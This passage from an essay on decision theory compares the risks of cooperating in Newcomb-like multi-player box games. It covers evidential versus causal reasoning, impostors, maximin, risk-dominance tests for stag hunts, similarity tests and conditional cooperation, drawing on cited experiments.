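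| Game | Cost if there is no correlation | Gain if it is complete | Chance of complete correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes, with r = 0.001** | $1,000 | $999,000 | 0.1% |
| **Oesterheld's game** | $5 | $33 | 13% |
| **Hofstadter's letter game** | $19 to $38 | $38 | 33% to 50% |

A causal decision theorist would reject the comparison because she thinks both acts have the same spread of payoffs and taking the thousand always pays more. On this view, leaving the thousand never protects Alice, and Alice can compare the risks of one-boxing and cooperating only after she accepts evidential or logical reasons for doing either.

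Someone who is unsure which theory is right might want to hedge. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist should follow EDT when it conflicts with CDT, even if she is much more confident in CDT, as long as enough other people's choices are correlated with hers. Their reason is that these correlations raise the stakes under EDT but not under CDT.

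A selfish player could hedge in a similar way when the prizes are this unequal. Against a 99% reliable predictor, leaving the thousand is worth $979,000 more under EDT than taking it, and $1,000 less under CDT. If she weights these amounts by her confidence in each theory, she should leave the thousand if she gives EDT more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. This assumes that a dollar under one theory counts as much as a dollar under the other, which is hard to justify. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who is certain of CDT.

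### Impostors

How much damage impostors do depends on the rule. Suppose Alice is playing with 100 others and leaves the thousand. Some of the others will choose as she does, and the rest are impostors. Under the proportional rule, one genuine match is enough to protect her from exploitation. Under the all-others rule, all 100 cooperators can be exploited by one impostor. If the organiser counts a majority, Alice is unharmed by up to 50 impostors but gets nothing if there are 51. In Hofstadter's letter game, she needs seven genuine matches if nobody else cooperates, so she can tolerate 12 impostors among the other 19 players.

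The payoff rule also affects how much anyone gains by deceiving Alice. In Lewis's game, Sue gets a million dollars if she can persuade Alice to leave the thousand. Under the proportional rule with 101 players, persuading Alice is worth only $10,000 to an impostor. Under the all-others rule, a lone impostor gains the million, but if there are two impostors, nobody gets it.

### The worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of leaving the thousand is nothing, and the worst outcome of taking it is $1,000, so a player who follows maximin always takes it. This holds under all the payoff rules and in Newcomb's problem, whether the others are 60% or 99.9% reliable. Only a player who considered a mismatch impossible could use maximin to justify leaving the thousand, because she would then be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000.

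The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that maximin makes more sense in zero-sum games, where a rational opponent tries to keep a player's score as low as possible. In the boxes games, the other players at worst want another $1,000 for themselves, and they don't want Alice to get nothing.

### Risk dominance

Risk dominance is a less extreme test for choosing between two equilibria. It applies to the everyone rule, which creates a stag hunt, but not to a prisoner's dilemma, where universal cooperation is not an equilibrium. If a player in a two-player stag hunt has no idea what the other will do, she can treat both acts as equally likely. By this test, as the Encyclopedia explains, she should defect if

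T + P > R + S.

Under the everyone rule with two players, T and P are both $1,000, R is $1,000,000 and S is $0, so leaving the thousand easily passes the test.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, give an example where the safe choice looks more attractive. A player can accept a bet that pays her $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs her $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both players do better if both accept, but each has reason to accept only if she is more than 90% sure that the other will. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

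They also compare four ways of extending the test to larger groups. All four agree when there are two players but usually disagree when there are more. For the boxes under the everyone rule, they give the following results:

- In Werner Güth's test, each player considers one other player at a time and assumes that everyone else will do the same as that player. Leaving the thousand then passes in a group of any size.
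- In John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's test, each player starts out believing that the others will either all leave the thousand or all take it, with some probability for each. An observer who considers every such probability equally likely would expect each player to leave the thousand with a probability of 99.9%. Leaving it passes if it is a good response to players like these, which it is with up to 6,904 others.
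- Güth and Kalkofen's test assumes that each of the others tosses a coin. Leaving the thousand passes with at most nine others.
- Van Damme and Carlsson's own test assumes that each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the small prize. Leaving the thousand passes with fewer than 1,000 players in all.

In their test, a player who estimates that the small prize is more than $1,000,000 will certainly take it. A player whose estimate is slightly lower thinks somebody else's estimate is probably above $1,000,000, so she takes it too, and the doubt spreads to players with lower and lower estimates. This resembles Hofstadter's reverberant doubt, but here the doubt stops spreading at a definite point. With n players, a player at the boundary considers every number of other cooperators equally likely, so she thinks there is a 1/n chance that all the others will cooperate. She should therefore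 leave the small prize if it is less than $1,000,000/n, which is about $9,900 with 101 players. This limit stays the same however accurate the estimates are.

The four tests give different results for Robert Wolf's button game, which has 20 players and a sure prize one-tenth the size of the large one. Holding back passes Güth's test. It also passes Harsanyi and Selten's, because the chance that 19 others all hold back is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%, which is more than the 10% a player needs. It fails the coin-toss test, and also van Damme and Carlsson's, because 1/20, or 5%, is less than 10%. So Wolf's decision to push the button is more defensible than Hofstadter first thought.

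The type of uncertainty matters as well as the amount. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance ε of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. Everyone else can still hunt the stag in equilibrium if (1 − ε)^(n − 1) is at least r. For the boxes with 100 others, ε can be as high as 6.7%. But in the test with inaccurate estimates, all the players estimate the same prize, and tiny errors can prevent cooperation in a large group. Van Damme and Carlsson think both models are useful and that the choice should depend on the situation.

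None of these tests settles what rational players should do. Harsanyi and Selten themselves prioritized an equilibrium that is better for everyone and considered risk only afterwards. Experiments suggest that people consider both. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, found that the advantage of the better equilibrium and its riskiness independently affected people's choices.

The number of cooperators needed also has a large effect. In an experiment in *Viable Nash Equilibria* (Kim, Min and Wooders, 2024), groups of 20 people chose whether to participate. Participants got €8 if enough people participated and nothing otherwise, while anyone who stayed out had a 50% chance of getting €8. When five participants were enough, 95% of people participated, but only 43% did when 17 were needed, which would be about nine people in a typical group. Raising the chance of winning by staying out to 75%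 lowered the 43% to 29%.

People would probably cooperate more in the boxes games, where the safe option is worth only a thousandth of the large prize. Their behaviour in very large groups is harder to predict. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* used a game about bank runs and found that when the better option was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups.

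### Requiring evidence of similarity

Alice can protect herself by cooperating only with people who pass some test of similarity. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her partner will choose as she does and a 90% chance that her partner is an impostor. If nine in ten genuine partners and one in ten impostors pass the test, a partner who passes has a 50% chance of being genuine, and one who fails has about a 1.2% chance.

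This test is valuable with a single partner and the payoffs of Hofstadter's letter game. Alice should cooperate only if the chance is more than a third, so she should defect without the test but cooperate with a partner who passes. The test is useless in Lewis's game. Even if her partner fails, the chance is still 1.2%, which is 12 times the threshold, so under EDT she should leave the thousand either way.

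A strict requirement can also create a risk if each player tests the other separately. In the threshold game from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program gets its own noisy reading of how much the two programs differ. With thresholds of 1, both always leave the thousand, but with thresholds of 0.9, each leaves it 90% of the time. Since the errors in the two readings are independent, there is a 9% chance that Alice's program leaves the thousand while Sue's takes it, in which case Alice gets nothing.

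The test must also measure similarity in how the players reason about the game. Oesterheld describes near copies who differ in a childhood memory, in basketball skill, or in the typeface of the letters they receive. These differences don't matter unless they affect that reasoning. An impostor could share all of Alice's memories and tastes and still reason differently about the game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggests two sources of information that would be harder to fake: a mediator who wants the players to cooperate, or evidence that the same code base produced both programs.

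### Cooperating conditionally

Programs that can read one another have a better safeguard. A strict FairBot never ends up with nothing, and its only risk is failing to recognise a partner that would cooperate, and so getting $1,000 instead of $1 million.

Showing one another what they intend to do gives people much weaker protection. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours cooperating only if the other player would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. The Encyclopedia asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out this intention when she would gain by ignoring it. An impostor is a player who shows the intention and then ignores it.

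The players could instead choose in turn, each seeing what the earlier players did. This removes the risk in a stag hunt. Suppose Alice and Sue play under the everyone rule and Alice goes first. If Alice leaves the thousand, Sue gets the million only by leaving hers too, so Alice can rely on her to do so.

In a prisoner's dilemma, taking turns does not help players who care only about their own payoffs. The Encyclopedia quotes David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return, so he doesn't help the other, and both lose their harvests. In Lewis's game, once Sue has seen Alice leave the thousand, Sue's choice is no longer evidence about Alice's, and her only remaining consideration is the extra $1,000 she would get by taking her own thousand. Seeing the other player's choice can therefore make acausal cooperation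 less safe.

Committing in advance works better when the other players don't exist yet. In one of Oesterheld's examples, Omega tells a player that it will copy her atom by atom tonight. Tomorrow she will play Oesterheld's 20-player game against the copies, with payoffs a thousand times higher. If she can commit today to cooperating, perhaps by self-hypnosis, she causes every copy to cooperate, and each player gets $38,000 instead of $5,000. Even a causal decision theorist has reason to commit, and none of the copies can be impostors. But the commitment cannot influence people who already exist, so it doesn't protect her among strangers.

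### Counting on as few players as possible

Alice can also work out how few genuine matches she needs and assume the worst about everyone else. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar idea, critical mass, for ordinary games. An equilibrium's critical mass is the smallest number m such that, in any group of m players, each does best by keeping to the equilibrium if the others in the group do, whatever players outside the group do. In their game that needs 17 participants, the equilibrium in which everyone participates has a critical mass of 17.

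In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, however many others cooperate. But an acausal reasoner can ask how many players, including herself, must have tied choices for all of them to gain by cooperating, whatever the rest do. With 101 players, it takes two under the proportional rule, 51 when the organiser counts a majority, and all 101 under the all-others rule. In Hofstadter's 20-player letter game, it takes 11.

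The proportional rule is therefore very forgiving. If each of the 100 others independently has only a 5% chance of being a genuine match, Alice has a 99.4% chance of having at least one. But the chances are not independent if all her evidence comes from a single description of the group. If that description is wrong, she might have no genuine matches.

Cooperating is less risky in a larger group if the number of cooperators needed stays the same. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when a group needed nine participants, 90% of people participated in groups of 20 and 37% did in groups of 10.

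De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, reach a similar conclusion in theory for groups of uncertain size. In their example, people decide whether to join an online platform. One in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. Joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and nothing otherwise, while staying out is worth 0.6. If the average group size is above about 6.4, an undecided person should join even if she expects every other undecided person to stay out, because the chance that the group includes at least one person who always joins is more than 60%.

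This does not carry over completely to the proportional rule, under which one genuine match is enough only with fewer than 1,000 others.

### When the one-boxer is safer

When players err independently, relying on many unreliable players can be less risky than relying on one reliable predictor. With 100 others and a counted majority, each of them needs to be only about 61% reliable for Alice's box to be full 99% of the time. Under the proportional rule, the same reliability gives her about a 99% chance of at least $500,000, with a standard deviation about half that of the one-boxer's payoff. She avoids the worst outcomes, but her expected payoff is lower, at only $610,000. Under the all-others rule, each player has to be about 99.99% reliable for her to have the same 99% chance of the million as the one-boxer.

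Under the proportional or majority rule, Alice is less likely than the one-boxer to end up with nothing if there is less than about a 1% chance that something makes all the others defect while she cooperates. Under the all-others rule, the chance of even one other player defecting must be that low. The one-boxer has good evidence that the predictor is reliable, because it has made thousands of correct forecasts, but Alice has to judge strangers from what little she knows about how they think. If she is 95% sure that they all reason as she does, and expects them all to take the thousand if they don't, she has a 5% chance of getting nothing under any of these rules, five times the one-boxer's.

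Even then, she risks only $1,000 for the chance of $1 million, as the one-boxer does. She risks more relative to her possible gain in games like Hofstadter's, where the reward for defecting is a substantial part of what is at stake.
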